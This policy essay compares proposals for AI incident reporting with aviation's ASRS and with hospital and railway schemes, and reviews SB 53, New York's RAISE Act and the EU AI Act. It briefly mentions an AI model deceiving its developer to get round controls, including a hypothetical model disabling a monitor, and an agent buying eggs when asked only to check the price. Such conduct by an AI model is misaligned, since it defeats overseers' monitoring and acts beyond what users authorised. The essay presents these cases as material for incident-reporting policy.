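Suppose an engineer ignored an alert before a harmful failure because the same monitor had raised forty false alarms that week. On CSET's form this might appear under "other factors" as weak governance or a lack of safeguards. Both labels are fair, but another company wouldn't learn from them to check how often its own monitor raises false alarms. Dixon and Frase want to know how far people trusted and relied on an AI system, but they expect investigators to find this out after significant incidents, so if the failure had been minor, nobody would ask the engineer.

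Shrishak's proposal is the closest to ASRS here, as he wants a short form and would let reporters say whether they made a mistake. ARI's hub falls somewhere in between. In the ARI memo, Croxton and colleagues want a report to make clear whether an incident arose by itself or from deliberate misuse, and what harm it caused or could cause. A reporter could add a full narrative, but they don't ask for one, and they are most concerned with protecting the specifications of AI systems. It is reasonable to want a technical record, because a language model can't explain its own mistakes reliably, as a copilot can. But a model card won't show why the people who built, tested and deployed a system thought it was safe.

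### Long forms and short ones

Croxton and colleagues want forms to "allow maximum information but require as little as possible". Reporting takes time, and companies worry about leaking sensitive information, so each compulsory question gives them another reason not to report. CSET worries instead about requiring too little. When Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the two main public databases, they found only six matching fields: an identification number, a title, a description, a date, and the names of the system's developer and deployer. Researchers can't use these fields to work out whether, for example, poor training data causes more harm in banking than in medicine. To make such comparisons, they need everyone who reports an incident to answer the same questions.

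The two groups' proposals are closer than their forms suggest, because both allow many details in a voluntary report but require few. Dixon and Frase wrote their list for mandatory reports, and CSET offers it to voluntary systems only as a template of "desirable" information. Dixon and Frase also accept that people are more likely to use a simple classification than a sophisticated one.

Optional questions can bias the data. *AI Incident Collection*, an earlier CSET explainer by Frase and Dixon, warns that organisations may omit information from voluntary reports out of self-interest. A company that skipped its safety tests has more reason than others to leave the question about safeguards blank, so an average of the remaining answers will overstate how well companies safeguard their systems.

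Requiring more structure in reports does not always produce better information. Frase and Dixon give the example of American banks, which must file a highly structured report on any transaction of more than $10,000. Criminals learned to move money without triggering the report. A later rule added a Suspicious Activity Report, with free text, room for pages of background and categories that officials update as new schemes appear. These reports are messier and harder to analyse, but much better for detecting new kinds of crime. A fixed list of AI harms would probably become outdated in the same way, because AI is changing quickly.

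One way round the problem is to ask for the information in stages. Frase and Dixon suggest that a death might require a quick report with basic details, followed later by an analysis of the cause, while a robot vacuum cleaner stuck on the stairs would require no report. NASA's analysts telephone the reporter when a report deserves more detail. Croxton and colleagues would let AIIRH's staff follow up credible threats, which could work similarly. Asking in stages moves work from the reporter to the host body, which then needs staff who know what to ask. Neither CSET's list nor ARI's memo estimates how many reports would be lost by adding a question. That number probably depends more on whether a company's lawyers object to the question than on the length of the form.

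### The search for a common definition

The OECD published a common reporting framework in March 2025. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible questions from four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and an international portal for product recalls, and cut them to 29. They kept ten because those appeared in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 because they filled gaps. Only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. Frase was among the many experts who contributed.

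This is a compromise between CSET and ARI, with a long list of items but only a short compulsory core. It also restores the narrative account, since every report must include a free-text description. The question about the AI system's role also covers human performance. Possible answers include errors by developers, operators and users, and over-reliance, as when a doctor accepts a wrong treatment that a diagnostic tool suggests.

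The questions from Perset and colleagues suit a confidential near-miss system less well. The submitter's details include an email address and an affiliation, and someone who narrowly avoided a disaster may have no supporting material they can safely share. The severity scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster" and has no separate category for near misses. The names of the AI system and the company behind it are optional. Perset and colleagues expect other bodies to adapt the questions, so a host body could fix most of these problems.

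The framework is non-binding, according to OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, the framework's entry in a catalogue of national and international AI policies. The OECD planned to test the framework by accepting outside submissions to its AI Incidents Monitor, which gathered cases from the news.

The vocabulary has begun to converge, since AIIRH and CSET's 2025 list both use the OECD's definitions, but the public databases still use their own. Agarwal and Nene report that the AI Incident Database counts "near harm" as an incident, while the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository requires the event to be public. That requirement would exclude nearly everything a confidential system is meant to collect. Even governments that adopt the OECD's definitions may apply them differently, because the OECD lets each jurisdiction decide which incidents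 and hazards to address. Shared definitions also don't settle how to handle a case serious enough to concern several countries. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for deciding when to take an incident beyond national authorities, and proposed some of its own.

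## Who would report, and whether they would have to

Reporting to ASRS is voluntary, and the reports come from individuals describing events in their own work. The AI proposals are aimed at companies at least as often as at individuals, and a company's reasons for reporting or not reporting differ from a pilot's.

### Who gets asked

Shrishak's proposal is the closest to ASRS. In the passages that Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote, he argues that near-miss reporting should be voluntary because reporters give their time and effort to make others safer, and he doesn't think the law should require that. He addresses developers, designers and deployers of AI systems, but it isn't clear whether he means firms or their employees. He proposes confidentiality for people who admit a mistake, which seems meant for engineers, but he also proposes immunity from fines, which regulators usually impose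 on companies. An engineer who left a safety filter switched off has no equivalent of a pilot's licence that a regulator could agree not to take away.

AIIRH would also be voluntary, and it would take reports from companies, researchers, civil society and the public. Croxton and colleagues suggest that contributors might see the hub's data earlier, or in more detail, than everyone else, an incentive that ASRS lacks. A contributor that didn't want its report shared could give up the early access, or keep that access by letting the hub circulate a redacted, anonymous version. This might attract a company whose security team wants to know how attackers are getting round other firms' safeguards, but it would mean little to someone who got bad medical advice from a chatbot.

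CSET's plan has three channels. Dixon and Frase define them as follows:

- Under mandatory reporting, organisations must report the incidents that regulations specify, usually to a government agency, and may face legal consequences if they don't.
- Under voluntary reporting, an agency or professional body invites reports from individuals and groups, often with clear guidelines.
- Under citizen reporting, the public, journalists and watchdog organisations report what they have seen or suffered.

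The voluntary channel catches what the mandatory rules miss, and Dixon and Frase think it may also soften resistance to mandatory reporting. They want the designers of the citizen channel to involve the groups that biased systems harm most. Of the governments they surveyed, only China's had rules on reports from the public, which required AI services to give people a way to complain.

The last two channels overlap. Dixon and Frase invite voluntary reports from "AI actors", a term they take from UNESCO, whose definition ranges from programmers to end users, so a customer could use either channel. It would probably be more useful to distinguish people with access to a system's inner workings from those who can see only how it affected them.

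CLTR's proposal, by Shaffer Shane, would instead begin with the government's own use of AI, so the first reporters would be departments and other public bodies. Ministers can instruct departments to report without new legislation, so this duty would be the easiest in any of the proposals to impose. But a public body such as a benefits office sees an AI system only after someone has bought or built it, so it could report little about a dangerous capability that a developer found before release.

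### An engineer's report and a company's

A pilot who reports a misheard clearance loses little and may have a penalty waived in return. A company has less reason to report an AI incident. As Brundage and colleagues recognised, it bears the embarrassment while others get most of the benefit, so a company acting alone will share too little, even if its managers want the industry to be safer.

To encourage companies to report, Croxton and colleagues rely on confidentiality, public trust and the goodwill of enforcement agencies. They treat employees separately, noting that individuals at OpenAI and Google have already been willing to come forward when they believed their employers were acting unsafely. The memo calls for whistleblower protections for people who do so.

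Whistleblowing also differs somewhat from the reporting ASRS collects. A pilot who writes to NASA about a missed altitude is usually describing their own mistake, not accusing anyone. An employee who reports that managers ignored a worrying test result is accusing the employer, which may have a different account of the test. If the company filed the report itself, it might describe a problem its staff had found and were fixing.

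Between these two is the engineer who wants to explain their own mistake. Suppose an engineer gives an AI agent the wrong permissions on a Friday and finds on Monday that it had internet access all weekend but did nothing harmful with it. This is about as close as AI gets to the pilot's misheard clearance. Nothing in CSET's plan would stop the engineer from using the voluntary channel. But Dixon and Frase attribute the low number of voluntary reports to the weak incentives of "entities and organizations", and don't discuss what would persuade an individual engineer to report.

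Dixon and Frase also exclude companies' internal incident records from their study. That is a reasonable limit for a paper, but it leaves out the equivalent of airlines' own reporting programmes, which now supply 85% of ASRS reports. An AI developer whose engineers already write up failures internally could forward copies with little extra work. However, the company would read each report first and could hold back embarrassing ones. Aviation partly avoids this problem because pilots who distrust their airline's programme can still report directly to NASA.

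### New York's hospitals

Dixon and Frase base much of their case against voluntary reporting on evidence from hospitals. The New York Patient Occurrence Reporting and Tracking System (NYPORTS), which is mandatory, recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, recorded 176 incidents from New York in its voluntary national scheme. Both figures come from a comparison of the two systems in *Lessons Learned from the Evolution of Mandatory Adverse Event Reporting Systems*, a 2005 paper by Ellen Flink and colleagues.

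The systems collect different sets of events. The Joint Commission asks for reports of "sentinel events", which cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. Its list in *Sentinel Events* (1999) includes fatal medication errors, suicides in round-the-clock care and operations on the wrong patient. NYPORTS covers these and many others, including blood clots, infected wounds and falls that break a bone. Hospitals also used it to report the blackout of August 2003. They filed 126 reports in two days, none of which described a patient death or serious injury caused by the blackout.

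11,028 is far too low to be the total, since NYPORTS received 30,416 reports in 2002 alone, according to the New York State Department of Health's *New York Patient Occurrence Reporting and Tracking System Report*. The smaller number must be a subset, most likely the most serious group of codes, which covers events such as unexpected deaths and lost limbs. If so, the comparison is fairer than it first looks, though the two lists still differ.

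Operations on the wrong patient make a better test, because both systems are meant to collect every case. The Joint Commission's voluntary system had reported 20 nationwide, from records going back to 1995, while New York's mandatory system alone had 27, according to Relias Media's *Study says wrong-patient procedures underreported*. Only about one American in fifteen lived in New York, so although the numbers are small and the periods may not match exactly, the voluntary system was clearly missing most of these cases, which supports Dixon and Frase on this point.

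It is less clear that the scheme failed because it was voluntary. A hospital that reported to the Joint Commission was admitting failures to the body that accredits it, much as pilots had to report to their own regulator before NASA took over. In the early years, the Joint Commission learned of only 29% of sentinel events from the hospitals themselves and 41% from the media, according to Relias Media's *Numbers show most reports from media*. The 176 incidents are therefore better evidence about voluntary reporting to an accreditor than about voluntary reporting to a neutral party.

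Dixon and Frase's second hospital comparison mistakes intermediaries for healthcare providers. They say that only 103 providers had registered with a federal voluntary programme, a tiny fraction of the country's 6,129 hospitals. But the list they cite is of Patient Safety Organizations, each of which collects reports from many hospitals, so the comparison doesn't show what share of hospitals take part. They are right that the programme's data are not representative, as the agency that runs it concedes.

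### What happened under the mandate

The Department of Health also checked whether hospitals were obeying the law, using the separate record New York keeps of every hospital stay. Officials searched these records for blood clots, heart attacks and wound infections at a small group of hospitals that had joined a patient safety project. Nurses then read the medical charts to decide which cases the hospitals should have reported. For the first five months of 2001, the hospitals had reported 32 of those 148 cases, or 22%.

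The department showed the hospitals these results and told them to look for what they had missed. For the rest of 2001, the hospitals reported 172 of 219 cases, or 79%. The legal duty was the same in both periods, but now somebody was checking, with the help of a $5.4 million federal grant. These hospitals had agreed to take part, so others may have responded less well.

New York also added leniency, part of what makes ASRS work, to its mandatory reporting system. In early 2001 the state ordered every hospital to search the previous two years for unreported incidents and let them submit what they found without penalty within a set period, according to *Using administrative data to improve compliance with mandatory state event reporting* (2002).

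Hospitals in the north-east of New York State reported 1,859 events per 100,000 patients discharged in 2002, compared with 1,046 in New York City. The Department of Health thought incomplete reporting explained most of the gap. It regarded the hospitals with the highest rates as the most aware of their own problems, so a hospital with few reports could be safer than its neighbours or just worse at noticing problems.

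Dixon and Frase say that New York used NYPORTS data to write new surgical protocols in 2001, and that these helped cut operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. A state newsletter from January 2004 shows such cases rising from 16 in 1998 to 35 in 2001, then falling to 18 in 2002. The protocols may well have helped, but it is hard to be confident because the numbers are small and the two official counts for 2002 disagree.

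NYPORTS, which was mandatory, left out near misses, a gap that matters more for AI. According to an article reprinted with the department's report, a medication error fell outside the rules if staff caught it in time to prevent serious harm to the patient. The most useful thing to learn from such cases is how someone stopped the harm.

### Crashes before and after 2021

The vehicle figures are weaker evidence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated 42 driver-assistance crashes before its 2021 reporting order and recorded 522 afterwards, but it had no voluntary reporting scheme for these crashes before the order. The figures therefore compare mandatory reporting with no reporting system, and don't show how many crashes companies would have reported voluntarily.

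Dixon and Frase also misdate the second period as July 2021 to May 2023. The two NHTSA summaries they cite came out in June 2022 and count crashes only to May of that year. The increase was therefore steeper, because the 522 crashes were reported over about ten months. But only 392 of them involved driver assistance. The other 130 involved automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which are a different technology.

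Of the 392 crashes, 273 involved Teslas, whose cars can send crash data to the manufacturer automatically. Other companies often had to wait for a customer or the police to tell them. For this reason, NHTSA cautioned against using the totals to compare manufacturers. A duty to report covers only the incidents a company knows about, so an AI developer that keeps poor records of what its systems do would report few incidents and still comply with the law.

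### Large voluntary schemes

England's health service, like ASRS with its more than 100,000 reports a year, has run a large voluntary scheme. In their CSET paper, Dixon and Frase conclude that places with mandatory reporting have seen higher reporting rates, a better safety culture and fewer adverse events. But one of the two studies they cite in their footnotes used data from England's National Reporting and Learning System, which *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* describes as the world's largest collection of patient safety incidents. English hospitals were then reporting to it voluntarily. The government made reports of deaths and severe harm compulsory only in 2010, the year after the study appeared.

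Voluntary reporting is still an unreliable way to count incidents. *Patient safety in primary care* cites an American study by Classen and colleagues, which found that it missed 90% of adverse events in hospitals. Mandatory reporting can miss cases too. The same article cites a study of 113 Swedish malpractice claims over deaths and serious injuries. Medical officers had reported only 20% of them to the national authority, although Swedish law requires such reports.

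How much incomplete reporting matters depends on what the reports are for. McGregor, of the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that customers trust aviation because the government collects accident data and knows how safe each mile of flying is. Calculating that rate requires a nearly complete count of accidents and a measure of how much people fly. ASRS can't supply either, and NASA doesn't use it to calculate accident rates. But one good report of a confusing chart is enough to get the chart corrected, even if forty other crews misread it and didn't report it.

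Dixon and Frase are right that volunteers won't give anyone reliable statistics on AI harm. But the voluntary schemes they examined closely offered reporters almost none of what NASA and the FAA offer pilots, so their evidence doesn't show that a voluntary channel would collect little of value. An AI reporting system is still unlikely to receive 100,000 reports a year, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of licensed pilots, while the few companies that train the most advanced models employ far fewer people who could report.

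### What the law now requires

In 2024, Dixon and Frase were encouraged by cybersecurity, where American lawmakers had started to replace voluntary standards with reporting deadlines. A 2022 law calls for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Banks have 36 hours to report incidents. AI law has since moved toward mandatory reporting too.

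After vetoing an AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to advise California. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), cites ASRS and favours a hybrid system in which developers must report and users may choose to. This is nearly the reverse of ASRS, in which insiders report voluntarily.

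Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, that September. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already included two sets of reporting duties, one for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and another for the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Applies from |
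|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | "Critical safety incidents" (see below) | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
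| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

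The European duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them in a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts. Three require actual harm:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
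2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The fourth part is unusual because it does not require anyone to have been hurt. A developer that caught its model disabling a monitor might have to report it, although a similar event in aviation would go to ASRS. The rest of the definition leaves a lot out. The theft of a model's weights would not qualify under the first part if nobody had yet been injured as a result. A dangerous capability that a company finds in testing, as in ARI's opening example, would not by itself count as a critical safety incident either. California does separately require the largest developers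 to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

All these duties fall on companies. SB 53 also requires the state to accept reports from members of the public, which gives California a version of CSET's citizen channel. But none of the three laws creates a system where an engineer can report a mistake in exchange for leniency, as a pilot can.

Regulators will also find it hard to check whether companies comply with these duties. New York's health officials compared hospitals' reports with an independent record of every patient's stay and found that hospitals were reporting about a fifth of certain cases. There is no independent record of what happens inside an AI company, so a year without reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody told the state.

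### Which events to make compulsory

The federal government had no comparable system when Kaustuv Basu wrote the Bloomberg Government report on 23 December 2025. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit that was calling for a national incident database, suggested to Basu in an interview that reporting be mandatory for the gravest events, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures could stay voluntary. One of Basu's examples, an AI agent that bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check the price, would presumably fall under voluntary reporting.

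Jeanmarie said that the idea of a systematic federal mechanism was "in the executive order". Basu's article doesn't name an order, but it then quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which Jeanmarie may have meant. The plan is a policy document that tells agencies to include AI in their existing incident response plans. The quoted passage supports preparing for AI incidents, but doesn't call for a database or require any company to report.

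Her split has a precedent in medicine. The National Academies' *To Err Is Human* (2000), which Dixon and Frase cite for the death toll from medical errors, recommended mandatory reporting of deaths and serious harm and encouraged voluntary reporting alongside it. A more recent study, *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting*, found that staff voluntarily told their hospitals about near misses and mostly minor events, which carried little risk of a lawsuit, while the compulsory national system dealt only with deaths.

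Shrishak would divide compulsory from voluntary reporting in much the same way as Jeanmarie, but Dixon and Frase's 2025 paper for CSET would make reporting near misses compulsory as well. That seems a mistake, at least at the start. A regulator can often find out about a death from someone other than the company, but it will rarely learn of a near miss that the company would rather not report. A rule this hard to enforce mainly burdens the firms that obey it. The case for CSET's approach is that a few near misses, such as a model nearly helping someone make a pathogen, are too important to leave to voluntary reporting. A short list of near misses that companies must report, similar to California's clause about deception, would cover those.

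Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Basu that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome for developers and could produce information that isn't very useful. He preferred a narrower focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities, which is close to Jeanmarie's mandatory list. They disagreed mainly about lawsuits. Thierer thought that reporting could expose companies to litigation, and that this would make such a policy hard to pass. Jeanmarie replied that a company that took part, learned from other firms' incidents and made improvements could show a court written evidence of its diligence. But the same records could also show that the company knew about a fault months before it hurt someone. The National Academies had seen this problem in hospitals, and wanted the law to prevent people suing a hospital from obtaining its voluntary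 reports.

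## Who would receive the reports

The FAA gave its reporting scheme to NASA, which had no power to punish people who reported their mistakes. Reynard, then director of ASRS, recalled in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the FAA did so because people in aviation had misgivings about describing their mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

NASA also understood the subject. Its Ames Research Center already had a branch that studied human factors, or how people work and make mistakes with machines. According to AOPA, the center had started work on its own voluntary, anonymous reporting scheme, modelled on a military one. Reynard adds that NASA also wanted the reports for its own research. An organization that uses the reports itself has a reason to read them carefully.

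NASA hired a contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, which set up an office next to its Ames Research Center and took on most of the processing of reports. Booz Allen Hamilton won the current contract in 2024. The host of an AI reporting system could also hire outside experts, but neutrality would be much harder to obtain from a contractor.

NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from soon after the system's 25th anniversary, gives much of the credit for pilots' trust to an advisory committee from across the aviation industry. Members helped to develop the programme, recommended it to their unions and reviewed proposed changes before NASA made them. Linda Connell, who directed ASRS, told AOPA that it also helped to have legislation naming NASA, and not just some third party, as the recipient. That presumably makes it harder for the FAA, which pays for the system, to move the reports to a body it has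 more influence over.

### Regulators and other hosts in nine industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim of RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They released the study in November 2025 and published it in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. Wei and Heim started with 22 industries and kept nine whose reporting systems were well documented, took reports from at least two kinds of people or organisations, and did not exist mainly for emergencies. They sorted the systems by seven design choices, including who receives the reports.

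Wei and Heim found that when the law requires companies to report, the reports usually go to a regulator, and the purpose is to hold companies responsible. The EU's AI Act follows this pattern for high-risk systems. Agencies that don't regulate generally run non-punitive systems, which companies or their employees use to learn from mistakes. Wei and Heim call ASRS the "gold standard" for a voluntary system of this kind. Few systems try to serve both purposes, because the fines that hold companies accountable also discourage them from reporting their mistakes. Governments that want both accountability and learning may therefore need two systems.

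Wei and Heim give another argument for a host that doesn't regulate, which is that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make its own work look bad. But they also cite evidence that products become safer when the public can report to a regulator, particularly one that can act on the reports. A person harmed by a chatbot isn't reporting their own mistake and may well want somebody punished, so a non-regulator like NASA would be a poor recipient for that complaint.

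This is good evidence of how governments usually arrange reporting. It is weaker evidence that the choice of host makes a system succeed, because Wei and Heim compared designs and didn't measure what happens to reporting when an industry changes its host. Their cases are also mostly American. Still, they show that the question has had little attention in AI, since 13 of the 30 articles they reviewed on AI incident reporting didn't specify who would submit the reports, who would receive them, or both.

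### A standards agency in NASA's place

Croxton and colleagues name NIST as the host, comparing it with NASA because neither enforces rules. They add that NIST has built good relationships with the people it would need to persuade by writing standards with companies. It also has some experience with this kind of data from running the National Vulnerability Database and a portal for disaster data. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had given NIST authority over guidance for testing AI systems, work they considered closely related to incident reporting.

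NIST could also use the reports in its own work, as NASA did, to build a shared classification of AI incidents and to improve standards. This proposal comes closest to reproducing both of NASA's advantages.

NIST's expertise is only a partial match. ASRS covers one industry, and a retired airline captain can understand a large share of its reports. AIIRH would cover trading systems that disrupt markets, biased software, security flaws and AI that helps people build weapons. NIST's specialists in measurement and software could assess some of these, but nobody is an expert in all of them. The hub would need several teams of analysts or a list of outside specialists to consult.

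Croxton and colleagues considered the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which funds and manages several incident reporting systems. A Senate bill from Mark Warner and Thom Tillis would have extended such reporting to AI security. Croxton and colleagues rejected CISA because they saw no reason to think it had the expertise to deal with algorithmic discrimination, or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The objection is fair for discrimination but odd for the other threats, because elsewhere in the memo they praise the Department of Homeland Security, to which CISA belongs, for its work on those threats, and they don't show that NIST knew more about them.

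CISA's other duties would have provided a better argument against sending it the reports. The 2022 law on critical infrastructure requires the agency to write the rules for compulsory cyber incident reports. A company might hesitate to report an AI near miss voluntarily to an agency that can also demand reports from it.

### The price of the hub

Croxton and colleagues estimate that AIIRH would cost $10–25 million a year to create and maintain, and they leave open where the money would come from. In a footnote, they base the lower figure on the initial funding for NIST's AI Safety Institute and the upper figure on the 2024 funding for the compulsory cyber reporting programme. But that programme's funding was $73.9 million, nearly three times the upper figure. They may have applied a discount because, as they note, the programme is mandatory and involves writing regulations, but they don't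 explain how they arrived at $25 million.

Neither programme is a voluntary reporting system, so ASRS would have been a better guide to cost. NASA puts the cost of processing ASRS reports at about $3 million a year. The contract it awarded in January 2024 for both ASRS and a similar railway scheme could be worth up to $38.4 million over about five years, or roughly $7.7 million a year. The lowest estimate for AIIRH is higher than either annual figure.

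The estimate could still be reasonable. NASA's contract doesn't cover the agency's own staff, and ASRS has had fifty years to work out its procedures. AIIRH would have to build its systems from nothing, store companies' technical secrets securely and recruit a wider range of experts.

Connell told InvestigateWest that ASRS had been "flat-funded since 1997" while the number of reports soared. About ten part-time experts handled them all, and Connell said the team could do more with more money. Congress would have to keep funding an AI hub as reports increased. Croxton and colleagues give the same cost range for every year and don't estimate how many reports it would cover.

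### Third parties, independent bodies and a ministry

Shrishak argues for keeping the database away from regulators because the host has to issue proof of submission while it still knows who sent the report. For that short time, it holds information that a regulator could use to impose a penalty. He also wants regulators to take a person's reports into account if a serious incident happens later. The passages that Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote don't name a suitable host.

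This division of labour is close to aviation's. NASA can't waive a penalty, and Reynard says it has always treated the waiver as a matter between the FAA and the aviation community. Shrishak's host would likewise depend on regulators to waive penalties as agreed. A charity like the one that runs Britain's CHIRP could fill the role if it hired people who understood AI. It would also need official support. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors to the privately run AI Incident Database come from civil society, which fits Shrishak's complaint that companies have little reason to report to such a database.

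Brundage and colleagues proposed a neutral third party to receive the reports, but allowed a different organisation to run the database. That organisation wouldn't need to know who had reported, so it could be a university or an industry body without putting anyone at risk.

The industry could also host the system. Stein-Perlman and colleagues raise the possibility of an Information Sharing and Analysis Center for AI, modelled on the centers through which companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. Such a center couldn't fine anyone and could easily find experts. But NASA warns in its anniversary paper that organisations running their own closed systems may be tempted to suppress information that embarrasses them or helps a competitor. A center that answers to the largest AI companies would face the same temptation.

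CSET sets a much looser requirement. Dixon and Frase would accept any independent external body, including a government agency. This rules out a company's own safety team but allows a regulator with the power to fine the company. Allowing such a regulator is sensible for CSET's mandatory channel, and Wei and Heim found the same arrangement in other industries. But the FAA turned to NASA so that voluntary reports would go to a body that couldn't penalize the people making them, and CSET doesn't require this for its voluntary channel.

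Dixon and Frase also favour a federated arrangement, in which government bodies, companies and non-profits all collect reports using the same standard. This could bring in reports from people who would never contact a federal agency. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. But having many organisations collect reports can also duplicate work. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. The US Coast Guard avoids this at its National Response Center, a single point of contact for oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, whose staff pass each report to the right agency. The shared standard would make reports easier to combine, but an engineer would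 still have to work out where to send one.

Shaffer Shane proposes building Britain's capacity inside DSIT, as part of the "central function" that supports AI regulation across government, perhaps starting with a pilot database. DSIT has the expertise because it contains the AI Safety Institute, a government team that tests advanced models. Shaffer Shane wants the institute to use early warnings from the reports in its risk assessments.

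DSIT isn't a general AI regulator, so it also partly meets the condition that the host can't punish. But it makes AI policy, and the reports could embarrass its ministers. Wei and Heim describe a similar conflict of interest for regulators. The conflict would be strongest over failures in the government's own use of AI, which is where Shaffer Shane would start. The advantage of DSIT is that it could act on reports. NASA can only alert others to a hazard, while a ministry that learns of someone using a model to develop a biological weapon can call on the rest of government within hours. In an emergency, that ability is probably worth more than neutrality, but it isn't when an engineer is reporting a mistake.

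### New names for the safety institutes

Both governments have since changed the institutions these plans relied on. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, which removed one of the main reasons for choosing NIST. That June, the Commerce Department turned NIST's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. The department told the center to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

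Like NASA, CAISI has no enforcement role, so the comparison still holds. Companies may even find CAISI easier to talk to. It would be a good place to report a dangerous capability that a company finds before release, which is ARI's opening example, but a less natural place to report a biased hiring tool. Members of Congress also introduced bills to establish or explore voluntary AI incident reporting at NIST, but Wei and Heim found that Congress had enacted none of them by July 2025.

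The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Shaffer Shane had listed bias and discrimination in foundation models among the incidents DSIT was likely to miss. If DSIT built his proposed system now, it would need people outside the institute to analyse reports of those incidents.

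### Hospitals and railways

If NASA's neutrality explained most of ASRS's success, other industries should get similar results by hiring NASA. Many countries have copied the design within aviation. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, the International Civil Aviation Organization encourages its members to set up similar systems, and an international group of existing schemes helps them do so. NASA has also tried the model in two other fields.

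In 2000 NASA agreed to create a Patient Safety Reporting System for the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national network of hospitals for former members of the armed forces. Staff could report confidentially to NASA as well as through the department's internal system. NASA therefore stood between workers and their employer. An engineer at an AI company is in a position more like theirs than like that of a pilot dealing with the FAA, a regulator.

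The scheme doesn't seem to have lasted, despite NASA's involvement. NASA's 2024 contract and the statement it filed in 2025 to renew approval of its reporting forms name only ASRS and the railway scheme. This alone doesn't show that the idea failed, since the department may have decided that its internal system was enough or that the money would be better spent elsewhere.

NASA also runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) for the Federal Railroad Administration, with the same contractor as ASRS and nearly identical forms. The main difference is that anyone in American aviation can write to ASRS, whereas C3RS works through agreements between the railway regulator and individual companies. Only workers whose companies have signed are offered protection from fines, action against their certificates and discipline by their employer in return for a report.

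Wei and Heim cite a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that only 23 of about 800 American railroads were taking part in the rail industry's reporting scheme. The total includes short local lines, but many of the largest companies were missing too. After a freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg wrote to each of the country's largest railroads urging them to join, as Railway Age reported. Some railroads that had joined later withdrew because they thought the scheme was ineffective.

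In its 2025 filing, NASA expected about 4,000 railway reports a year, compared with 126,000 from aviation. The gap is smaller if only reports from individuals are counted, because airlines forward all but 18,900 of the aviation reports. No railroad forwards reports.

A scheme that receives few reports also spends more on each one. NASA spends about as much on processing railway reports as aviation ones, or roughly $750 per railway report against $24 per aviation report. At the railway rate, AIIRH's budget would pay for between 13,000 and 33,000 reports a year. That may be plenty for AI, but Congress shouldn't expect each report to cost as little as it does in ASRS.

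Unlike the railways' system, AIIRH would accept reports from anyone, so no company could keep its staff out by refusing to sign an agreement. Wei and Heim still doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines have. The companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details of their models, which analysts might need to understand a failure.

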